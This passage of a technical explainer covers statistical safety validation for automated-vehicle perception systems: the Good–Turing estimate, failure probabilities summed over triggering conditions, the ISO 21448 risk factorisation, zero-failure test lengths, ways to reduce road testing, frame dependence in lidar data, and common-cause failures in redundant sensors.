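or 0.4%. About one encounter in 250 should therefore be of a new type, at least at first.

This works because an encounter removed at random from the 10,000 has a 40 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type, in which case its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being a new type if it comes from the same kind of traffic.

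The reasoning can also be written out. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an encounter is of type $i$, and assume that encounters are independent. The expected value of $N_1/N$ and the expected chance of an unseen type are then

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}.$$

The two sums differ only by an extra factor of $(1-p_i)$ in each term, which is almost 1 for rare types. Common types add almost nothing to either sum, because they are very unlikely to be absent from 10,000 encounters. The developers don't need to know how many types exist or how rare they are.

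In the invented fleet with a few common kinds of surprise, almost none of the ten kinds will have occurred exactly once, so by this estimate the next surprise will almost certainly be of a familiar kind. In the fleet with many rare kinds, about 99 of the 100 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 99%.

The result depends on how developers define a type. If they decide that a child behind a van and a child behind a lorry are the same type, two types seen once become one type seen twice. Merging 30 of the 40 single types into more common ones would reduce the estimate from 0.4% to 0.1% without any change in the traffic or the vehicle. No level of detail is obviously correct. ISO 21448 suggests distinguishing rain, sleet, snowfall, hail and fog, among others, while Graubohm and colleagues found a few broad categories,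 such as rainfall and a wet road, sufficient for their purpose. Developers should at least settle their definitions before they look at the data.

The estimate also assumes that the encounters represent the traffic the vehicle will meet. Ten thousand encounters in summer are weak evidence about new types in winter, and a hundred encounters on one street during one afternoon are not independent. Generated tests are unsuitable for the calculation because how often a type appears in them depends on the generator, not on traffic. As with safety performance indicators, the count omits objects that nobody notices, so the estimate may be too low for the objects the vehicle perceives worst.

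Finally, the 0.4% is the probability of meeting a new type of encounter, not the probability of failure. A new type may be harmless, such as a pedestrian in an unusual hat whom the detector still recognises, or dangerous, such as a person lying in the road whom it misses. The Good–Turing estimate is based on counts of types and does not account for their severity. A fleet could reduce its chance of meeting something new to 0.01% and still face most of its remaining risk in those few encounters.

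## How can triggering conditions be turned into a failure probability?

The Good–Turing estimate concerns conditions nobody has met yet. For known conditions, developers can estimate how often the system will fail if they know how often each condition occurs and how often the system fails under that condition.

### The sum over conditions

Suppose a detector fails in an encounter with a pedestrian if it doesn't report the person early enough for the car to stop. Nobody can list every input that leads to such a failure, but developers can assign each encounter to exactly one condition, such as "clear day" or "rain at night".

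The rest is counting. If 10,000 of a million encounters take place in rain at night and the detector fails in 1 of every 200 of these, rain at night accounts for 50 failures. Adding the failures from every other condition and dividing by a million gives the overall failure probability. In symbols, with $c$ for a condition,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

The following values are invented. They describe a town where, to keep the table short, it never rains by day:

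| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure probability in this condition | Product | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% |
| Dry night | 9% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% |
| Rain at night | 1% | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% |
| All | 100% | – | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The detector fails about once in 14,700 encounters (6.8 × 10⁻⁵), and about 74% of the failures occur in the 1% of encounters that take place in rain at night. Making the detector ten times as reliable on clear days would reduce the overall failure probability by only 12%, while halving the failure probability in rain at night would reduce it by 37%. Keeping the cars in the depot on wet nights would reduce the overall probability to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

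The total also changes with the weather. In a wet year, rain at night might rise to 3% of encounters and clear days fall to 88%. The total would then be

$$0.88 \times 10^{-5} + 0.09 \times 10^{-4} + 0.03 \times 5 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about two and a half times as high, although the detector performs exactly as before in each condition. A team that had measured only the average failure probability could not have predicted this.

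### From missed pedestrians to injuries

If the car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, a failure probability of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter means about one failure every 740 hours. Many of these failures will hurt nobody, because the pedestrian stays on the kerb or steps back in time. An acceptance criterion usually limits harm, so developers need a way to estimate harm from the failure rate.

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 gives an example. It breaks down the acceptable rate of a harm, $A_H$, into four factors:

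$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}.$$

$R_{HB}$ is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. $P_{E|HB}$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm, $P_{C|E}$ is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and $P_{S|C}$ is the probability that the result reaches a certain severity. Developers solve the equation for $R_{HB}$ to find how often the behaviour may occur.

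Take a car that sometimes brakes hard for no reason, again with invented values. The acceptance criterion allows one serious injury from this cause in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. A vehicle is close behind in 1 case out of 10, its driver then fails to avoid a collision in 1 case out of 10, and 1 in 100 of these collisions seriously injures someone. The acceptable rate of unwanted braking is then

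$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} = 10^{-4}\ \text{per hour},$$

or once in 10,000 hours. Without this step, developers would have to treat every instance of unwanted braking as if it injured someone. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe that simpler comparison as conservative. They also point out that the factorisation has no confidence levels for its individual terms. They consider this tolerable if developers treat the result as a refined threshold, since many established benchmarks have no confidence levels either.

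### Three faults and a corrected bound

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the factorisation, one of which is that each probability depends only on the factor immediately before it. The probability of a severe outcome, for example, should depend on the hazardous behaviour and the circumstances as well as on the loss of control. A rear-end collision on a motorway is more likely to injure someone seriously than one in a car park, and a probability averaged over both could be badly wrong for either.

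Another fault is that the formula includes only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. Suppose a car can injure its passengers by braking or swerving for no reason. If the developers allow each behaviour to cause injuries at the acceptable rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the total can reach twice that rate. The annex doesn't add the rates together or mention that this is a simplification.

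Finally, the annex assumes that the three probabilities are "known from field data", even though they depend on the system under test and so are not the same for every vehicle.

The factorisation also starts with the hazardous behaviour, so triggering conditions don't appear in it at all. Diagrams in ISO 21448 show the "occurrence" of triggering conditions as a contributor to risk, but the standard does not formally define the term. Putze and colleagues define it as the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation, and make it the first factor in a corrected formula. Let $T$ be a triggering condition, $B$ a hazardous behaviour, $E$ a hazardous event and $H$ the harm. Then

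$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T).$$

The sum covers every triple of triggering condition, behaviour and event that can lead to the harm. Conditioning each probability on everything earlier in the chain removes the first fault, and adding up the triples removes the second. If an acceptance criterion applies only to injuries of a certain severity, developers multiply each term by the probability of that severity.

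The truck with ice on its roof shows how the formula works. The same injury, from ice hitting the car, can come about through two triples. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one trip:

| | Car follows too closely | Car evades badly |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Ice on the truck ahead: 10⁻³ | Ice falling from the truck: 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazardous behaviour | Keeps its usual distance: 0.5 | Starts a poor evasive manoeuvre: 0.3 |
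| Hazardous event | Ice falls: 10⁻³ | A car alongside cuts the manoeuvre short: 0.2 |
| Harm | Ice injures an occupant: 0.05 | Ice injures an occupant: 0.1 |
| Product | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sum is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. It is an upper bound because it counts an injury twice when both triples occur on the same trip, as when the car follows too closely, the ice falls, and the car then evades badly. If the bound is too high to be useful, developers can subtract the overlap, but they then have to estimate how often the triples occur together.

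The bound is valid only if the harm never occurs in any other way. Every probability in it also needs its own evidence, or at least a reason to accept data from other vehicles. Putze and colleagues leave open how to obtain these probabilities.

### Why exposure depends on how the car drives

Even an automated car's chance of having a truck in front of it depends on the car itself. The chance rises if the car drives mostly on motorways, if its operational design domain (ODD) covers only traffic jams, or if it can drive itself only while following another vehicle. Putze and colleagues therefore object to a study that estimated exposure from recordings of experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. An automated car might take a different route, or leave such a long gap ahead that other drivers keep cutting in.

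In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider exposure largely independent of the detector, because replacing one detector with another does not usually change where the car goes. They make an exception for cars whose driving rules account for a detector's weaknesses, such as one that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there.

These positions are compatible because Putze and colleagues consider the whole driving system, while Salay and colleagues consider one component. But the exception could easily matter in practice. If the developers install a better detector and let the car use busy roads, its failure probability in crowded scenes falls, but the share of crowded scenes rises. Test results from the old routes would overstate the improvement.

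### Evidence from separate components

Developers don't have to measure all the factors in the same test drives. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how to combine statistics about the road with tests of the perception system. In their example, a car drives at a constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. It brakes when the estimated distance to the nearest object falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the system has several chances to respond while there is still room to stop. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is

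$$\text{objects per km} \times P(\text{the car fails to brake in time}).$$

The car fails to brake in time only if every estimate is above the threshold. Whatever misleads the system in one frame, such as an unusual shape, will probably mislead it in the next, so the failure probabilities of the separate frames cannot simply be multiplied. If each of ten frames has a failure probability of 0.001, multiplying gives 10⁻³⁰, but in the worst case all ten frames fail together and the probability is still 0.001. Vaicenavicius and colleagues cannot rule out this worst case, so they use the failure probability of the most reliable frame as an upper bound for the whole approach.

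Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. Traffic statistics show that there is less than one object per 100 km, with error probability $\alpha_1$, and tests show that the perception system fails with a probability below 0.001, with error probability $\alpha_2$. The collision rate is then below

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}\ \text{per km},$$

which meets the target. Either estimate could be wrong, so the confidence in the result is at least $1 - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)$. With 5% for each, it is at least 90%. It rises slightly, to 90.25%, if the two estimates come from independent data.

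The same method can show that a car is unsafe. To do this, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors in different frames are independent, which favours the car. If the car still misses its target, the cause is the system rather than an overly cautious calculation. For example, if the car has four chances to detect an object and fails at each with a probability of 0.2, it fails at all four with a probability of 0.0016. With one object per 100 km, it would have 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, which is above the target.

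For a perception system with a failure probability of 0.05 at each of the four chances, the two calculations give 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per km. The actual rate could fall anywhere between them, depending on how the system's errors are related. The target of 10⁻⁵ is within this range, so the developers could not show whether the car is safe.

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO has included the method in an annex of ISO 21448. They see a major limitation if the probabilities depend on the system, because there is no established way to adjust figures from an earlier system for a new one. The original example also treats unnecessary braking as harmless, since no other vehicle is following. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest estimating how often particular triggering conditions cause false detections and adding these to the model. They warn that if nobody understands how a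 system works, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of conditions.

### A safety case for a lidar detector

Salay and colleagues use the sum over conditions in a safety case. They list driving situations in which perception errors can cause a crash. For each situation, they multiply three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that the detector makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and that such a sequence ends in a crash. They then add these products and an allowance for unlisted situations to get an upper bound on the probability of a crash.

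Salay and colleagues analyse one situation, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar frames a second. One missed frame need not be dangerous, so they calculated how many would cause a crash. In the worst case, losing track of the stopped car for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough. The tracking software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

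An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the stopped car in each frame with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

Salay and colleagues estimated $p$ from KITTI, a set of recordings from summer days in Karlsruhe, Germany. They expected the detector to perform worse in crowded scenes, which they defined as having more than ten objects within 40 metres, and treated these separately:

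| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of the miss rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit of the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Product | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sum is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. They assumed that the car meets a stopped car at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash. This gives up to one crash every 5,000 km, which would be poor for a real car, but the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

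About 89% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them. Their contribution is large because there were only 67 test frames, which makes the interval for the miss rate wide. The detector missed three cars in those frames, and with so few misses, the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used for the interval is rough. An exact binomial interval extends to about 15% instead of 11%, which would raise the bound from about 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻³. The largest term in this sum therefore shows where the developers need more data, not necessarily where the detector is weakest.

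The assumption of independent misses has an even greater effect. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If 1 in 100 stopped cars were of a type the detector never recognised, at least 1% of approaches would contain 14 misses. That rate is 100 times the calculated bound, but it is compatible with a miss rate of about 5% per frame.

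### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such estimates up to date with data from the road. The method is intended for components running in "shadow mode", in which they process real sensor data without controlling the car. Developers divide the ODD into situations, such as "rainy night", and estimate the component's reliability in each. They express the estimates in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that records how much evidence supports a number. If a detector has found $r$ people in a situation and missed $s$, the estimated probability of finding the next one, and the uncertainty of the estimate, are

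$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed share and the uncertainty approaches zero. When the situation is uncertain, the car divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs, as in the sum over conditions.

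The researchers first tested the method on simulated data with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, whose failure rates they had set. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, and those for rare situations remained the most uncertain. The car's situation was always known in the simulation, so the test didn't show how well the method divides evidence.

They then trained YOLOv12, an object detector for camera images, on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled road images. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images, sorted by weather and time of day, and counted each labelled person as found or missed:

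| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled estimate is close to the result for clear days and hides the poor result in fog. Twenty-two people is a small sample, but the 95% interval for fog, based on the same formula, runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the 65% for clear days. The interval assumes that the 22 results are independent, which may not be true if several people appear in the same image.

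Combining the separate estimates gives the same overall share as pooling, 65.3%, as expected, because the shares of the situations come from the same images. The uncertainty is about 21 times as high, at 0.0017 instead of 0.00008, because the combined estimate also reflects the scarcity of data in rare situations and uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as high. But 0.0017 is still small, and an engineer who saw only the combined estimate would not know about the fog.

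Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where the estimate is low and certain, and collecting more data where it is adequate but uncertain. They put foggy dawn and dusk in the second group, although finding 25% of people is hardly adequate. Their advice for fog, to restrict the car's use or prioritize more tests there, is sound whichever group fog belongs in.

Changing the assumed starting value from 10% to 90% moved the estimate for clear days by less than 0.1 percentage points, but raised the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3%. In an extreme case, the images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For this situation, the method estimates that the detector finds 33% of trucks, with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a simple count would give 0%.

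In another test, the researchers deliberately assigned some of the results from clear days to other situations. They conclude that such mistakes blur the differences between situations but do not lead to overconfidence. Their formula suggests that the mistakes can cause overconfidence in rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results, or about 42 people, were wrongly assigned to foggy dawn and dusk, the estimate there would become much less accurate, doubling to about 51%, while its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

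The study has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues point out. A missed person counts the same whether they are close to the car or far away and mostly hidden, so the 35% of people missed on clear days is not the probability of a dangerous failure. The method gives old results the same weight as new ones, even if the detector's performance has since changed. Adding more factors would leave many situations with little or no data. The researchers have applied the method to only one component at a time.

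### What the sum assumes

All these calculations need a complete list of conditions. If the three conditions in the invented town covered only 99.9% of encounters, and the detector could fail in all the others, the upper bound on the failure probability would rise from 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³. The unlisted conditions could therefore add more to the failure probability than all the listed ones combined. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance for unlisted driving situations on a US classification that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. But those crashes mostly involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

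The failure probability also has to be stable within each condition. "Rain at night", for example, covers pedestrians in both light and dark clothes. If one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes and the detector fails only with them, a 0.5% failure probability for the whole condition means 5% for those pedestrians. In a town where three in ten wear dark clothes, the probability for the whole condition would be 1.5%. Developers could make clothing a separate factor, but they would then have less data for each condition.

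The calculation needs the correct share for each combination of factors, and multiplying the factors' separate shares may not give it. In the invented town, 10% of encounters are at night and 1% are in rain. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1% for rain at night, but the true share is 1%, because it rains only at night. With the wrong share, the total failure probability would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, a third of its true value. CUBICS multiplies beliefs about separate factors, so the factors must be independent. Salay and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for lighting and left turns at intersections, but not for poor visibility and slippery roads, since rain causes both.

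Finally, the link from misses to harm has to hold in each condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima distinguish conditions that affect what the sensors receive from those that affect whether a mistake leads to harm. The colour of an obstacle affects only the camera image, and a slippery road only the braking. Rain can affect both. Suppose a failure injures the pedestrian with a probability of 0.1 on a dry road and 0.3 in rain. The probability of injury per encounter is then

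$$1.8 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.1 + 5 \times 10^{-5} \times 0.3 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If the developers instead multiplied the total failure probability by the average over all encounters, 0.102, they would get 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the correct figure. Putze and colleagues' bound avoids this error because the triggering condition remains in every factor. But developers then have to estimate the probability of injury separately for each condition, including rare ones with few observations.

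## How much data does such a probability need?

Developers need many observations to show that a failure is rare, but they may have only a few from a rare condition. Annex C.3 of ISO 21448 gives a rule for calculating how long a road test must last before developers can claim that a hazardous behaviour is rare enough. The rule covers the simplest case, in which the behaviour never occurs during the test.

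### The zero-failure rule

Let $A$ be the tolerable rate of the behaviour per hour and $\tau$ the length of the test in hours. Divide the test into $n$ short intervals. If a system is exactly at the limit, the behaviour occurs in each interval with a probability of about $A\tau/n$. The probability that it occurs in none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{A\tau}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-A\tau}$$

as the intervals get shorter. A worse system has a smaller chance of getting through the test. Developers choose an error probability $\alpha$, the chance they are willing to take of passing a system that misses its target, and make the test long enough for $e^{-A\tau}$ to fall to $\alpha$:

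$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(\alpha)}{A}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3. A tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore requires about 30 million hours without an event. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years.

If the tolerable rate of harm is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and only one hazardous behaviour in 1,000 causes harm, the factorisation of risk allows the behaviour itself to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. About 30,000 hours of driving are then enough to test for that rate, and the same thousand cars could drive them in 30 hours. This reduction in driving depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If one behaviour in 100 causes harm, a successful test shows only that the rate of harm is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that limit is ten times too high.

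ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the example in the standard uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula gives a factor of about 4.2, and 4.6 would be correct if the example used 63%. They also note that the annex uses the symbol α for confidence. An engineer who put 0.95 into the formula above instead of 0.05 would plan a test 58 times too short.

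A pass at 95% confidence does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting its target. It means that a system worse than the target would have passed at most 5% of the time. A good system can also fail. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing one or two events in exchange for a longer test, as these figures for a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour show:

| Events allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
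|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

Developers have to choose the row before they start testing. Suppose they plan for no events, observe one, and then extend the test to 47,400 hours to try to pass with one. A system exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The zero-failure rule requires them to start a new test instead.

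### What the rule assumes

The derivation treats events as independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of five, because whatever misleads one car also misleads the next four that pass it. At the same average event rate, groups are five times rarer than independent events would be. A system at the limit then has about a 55% chance of completing the 30,000 hours without an event, instead of 5%.

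The rate also has to stay constant after the test. If lenses become scratched with age and the rate doubles in the third year, a test of new cars will not reveal the increase.

Finally, the test drives have to represent the traffic and weather in which customers will use the system. Suppose it snows during 2% of operating hours but never during the test, and the hazardous behaviour occurs once every 100 hours in snow and never in other weather. The average rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, twice the limit, yet the system is certain to pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore want developers to justify their choice of routes as part of the argument.

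### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt, funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. They used their own judgement to rate each on how well developers can quantify the reduction, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing for practical use, and how much developers need to know about the system's internals.

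| Approach | How it would reduce driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Split the acceptance criterion | Allow for behaviour that causes no harm | The probabilities may depend on one another |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | Estimate a frequent precursor separately | Figures from earlier systems may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Test each channel against a weaker target | Channels may fail together |
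| Lower the confidence | Accept a higher error probability | Developers need a good reason |
| Test sequentially | Continue after an event instead of starting again | It rarely shortens a test without events |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Start from knowledge of earlier systems | No standard way to turn this knowledge into numbers |
| Choose high-yield routes | Drive where problems are likely, then correct for the bias | Nobody has demonstrated the correction for whole routes |
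| Extrapolate from near misses | Estimate rare events from less extreme ones | The result depends on how developers measure closeness |
| Replay old recordings | Adapt them to the new vehicle's sensors | No published method validates the adaptation |
| Test selected scenarios | Use simulation or a test track | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

The review found no proposals to lower the confidence as a method, but includes this option because it is an obvious way to shorten a test.

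Splitting the hazardous behaviour into parts can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculated sample sizes for their car on a single-lane road, with a target of less than one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence. They assumed that the true object frequency and miss probability were each half the permitted value. For an 80% chance of success in each part, they would need 15,922 tests of the perception system and about 26,500 km of road observations, compared with 2.3 million km under the zero-failure rule.

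However, the car in this example meets an object only once every 2,000 km, so 15,922 encounters on the road would take about 32 million km. Developers can avoid that driving only by placing the objects themselves, for instance in a laboratory, and the results are valid only to the extent that those objects resemble the ones on real roads.

Sequential testing is useful mainly when events occur. At an error probability of 1%, it can end sooner than a failure-free test only if the developers accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that performs as well as they hope.

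With Bayesian statistics, developers start with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs about the rate before the test, and update it with the results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, leads to the same 30 million hours as the zero-failure rule. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only about 19 million, a difference of 11 million hours that comes entirely from the prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

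They are more optimistic about extrapolating from near misses. They cite Åsljung and colleagues, who estimated collision rates from recordings of ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than a conventional test, but they varied with the measure used to judge how close a situation had come to a collision.

None of the ten approaches fully replaces road testing. Simulated sensors and surroundings are not yet accurate enough, and a scenario description probably cannot include every influence that matters on a real road. Developers also need recordings of real traffic to check whether their scenarios cover it. Combining approaches may further reduce the amount of test driving needed, but each relies on its own assumptions.

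Official guidance does not always follow from the calculation either. A draft of the specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests a similar amount of road testing for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over as for current systems under constant supervision. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual derivation would set an unachievable target for the more automated cars.

### Frames or sequences?

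A lidar that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so developers might hope to collect enough data in an afternoon. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Milin Patel and Rolf Jung, Kempten University of Applied Sciences, October 2026) examines how much such data can establish.

They studied false detections of cars, using groups of four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting values. A detection counted only if at least three of the four networks produced a box for it. They measured its uncertainty in two ways, by how much the boxes differed in position and size and by how low the networks' confidence was that a car was there. The software rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The goal was to keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, within a limit.

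Patel and Jung selected a threshold under one condition so that it met the limit with 95% confidence, then applied it unchanged under another. They compared near with far distances on both KITTI and nuScenes, a larger collection of recorded drives. On nuScenes, they also compared clear weather with rain. As a control, they transferred thresholds between the two datasets, each of which had its own detector. They used a statistical test to classify each transfer as still meeting the limit, no longer meeting it, or inconclusive.

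The researchers ran eight transfers, counting both directions, each with two uncertainty measures, three limits and five random divisions of the data, for a total of 240 outcomes. Only the 1% limit was an actual performance target, while the 5% and 10% limits were exploratory. They also tried limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, but had too little data to select any threshold.

When they counted every frame as independent, they could decide 168 of the 240 outcomes. At the 1% limit, one transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions of the data. Two transfers between distances failed in some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. At the 10% limit, thresholds transferred to far distances and to rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure. Thresholds transferred in the opposite directions always held.

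With a threshold selected in clear weather for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain. A common performance score did not reveal this problem. The score measures how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect, and it went from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty measure worked about as well as before, but there were more wrong detections to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames.

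Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a transfer, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in some cases almost none. A detector that reports nothing makes no false detections, so Patel and Jung want a second target for the share of real cars that reach the planner.

The frames were not independent, however. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, with labelled frames half a second apart, so neighbouring frames show the same cars from almost the same position. When the researchers counted each recorded sequence as one observation, they could decide only 5 of the 240 outcomes. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and the threshold held in each. The failures in rain and at far distance were no longer statistically established.

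A version of the zero-failure rule explains why. If each of $n$ independent units contains an error with probability $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. To show that $p$ is below 1%, developers need at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 units without an error. This is the minimum for selecting a threshold. Testing it takes another 368, because the test allows for errors in both directions and so has an error probability of only 2.5% in each. One false detection in any unit raises these numbers.

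The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 24 are in daylight rain. Selecting and testing a threshold for rain would take 667 rain scenes, about 28 times as many. At 20 seconds each, they would amount to less than four hours of recording. The difficulty is that they have to come from different drives, because scenes from a single drive share the car, the day and the weather.

Counting sequences may be too strict, since 20 seconds of driving can contain more than one independent observation. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for such cases. If each of $k$ groups contains $m$ observations and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

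$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The 150 scenes have about 40 frames each, or 6,019 in all. If the correlation between frames in the same scene is 0.1, the 6,019 frames provide as much information as about 1,200 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, only as much as about 290. Patel and Jung plan to estimate the dependence between frames but have not yet done so.

The experiment covers one type of detector and one class of object. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training, and their combined detections matched fewer than half of the labelled cars. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change. These limits affect the measured error rates, but the minimum numbers of units would be the same for any detector.

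### Two channels that miss the same person

Redundancy seems to offer a way around these numbers. Suppose a car has two detection channels, one with a camera and one with a lidar, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person with a probability of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}.$$

The zero-failure rule requires about 30,000 encounters to show that a channel misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Testing the pair of channels directly against a miss probability of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million encounters.

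If 1% of each channel's misses have a common cause that makes both fail, these shared misses alone have a probability of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The independent misses add only about 10⁻⁸, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all misses were independent. Reducing either channel's independent misses would barely lower that rate.

The channels don't need a shared part or shared software for this to happen. Suppose fog affects 1% of encounters, each channel misses 0.9% of pedestrians in fog, and each misses about 1 in 100,000 otherwise. Each channel's overall miss probability is still 10⁻⁴. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the joint probability is

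$$0.01 \times 0.009^2 + 0.99 \times (10^{-5})^2 \approx 8 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This is about 80 times the figure for full independence. The weather degrades both channels at once, so when one misses, the other is more likely to miss too.

Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing sensors with different weaknesses. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that light determines a camera's signal but should not affect a lidar's. They expect the remaining errors to be only weakly dependent once the analysis accounts for the atmosphere and the layout of the scene. ISO 21448 allows developers to set lower test targets for redundant channels if they analyse whether the channels are independent. Betschinske and colleagues say that a complete second channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

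Proving from road data that the two channels fail independently would take as many encounters as testing the pair directly. To reach 10⁻⁸ for the pair, the second channel may miss at most 1 in 10,000 of the people whom the first has missed. Showing this takes 30,000 misses by the first channel, all caught by the second. The first channel misses one person in 10,000, so the developers would need 300 million encounters. They could manage with fewer only by provoking misses deliberately, for example in a fog chamber, or by giving physical reasons why the two sensors should fail in different circumstances.

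### One pickup, two collisions

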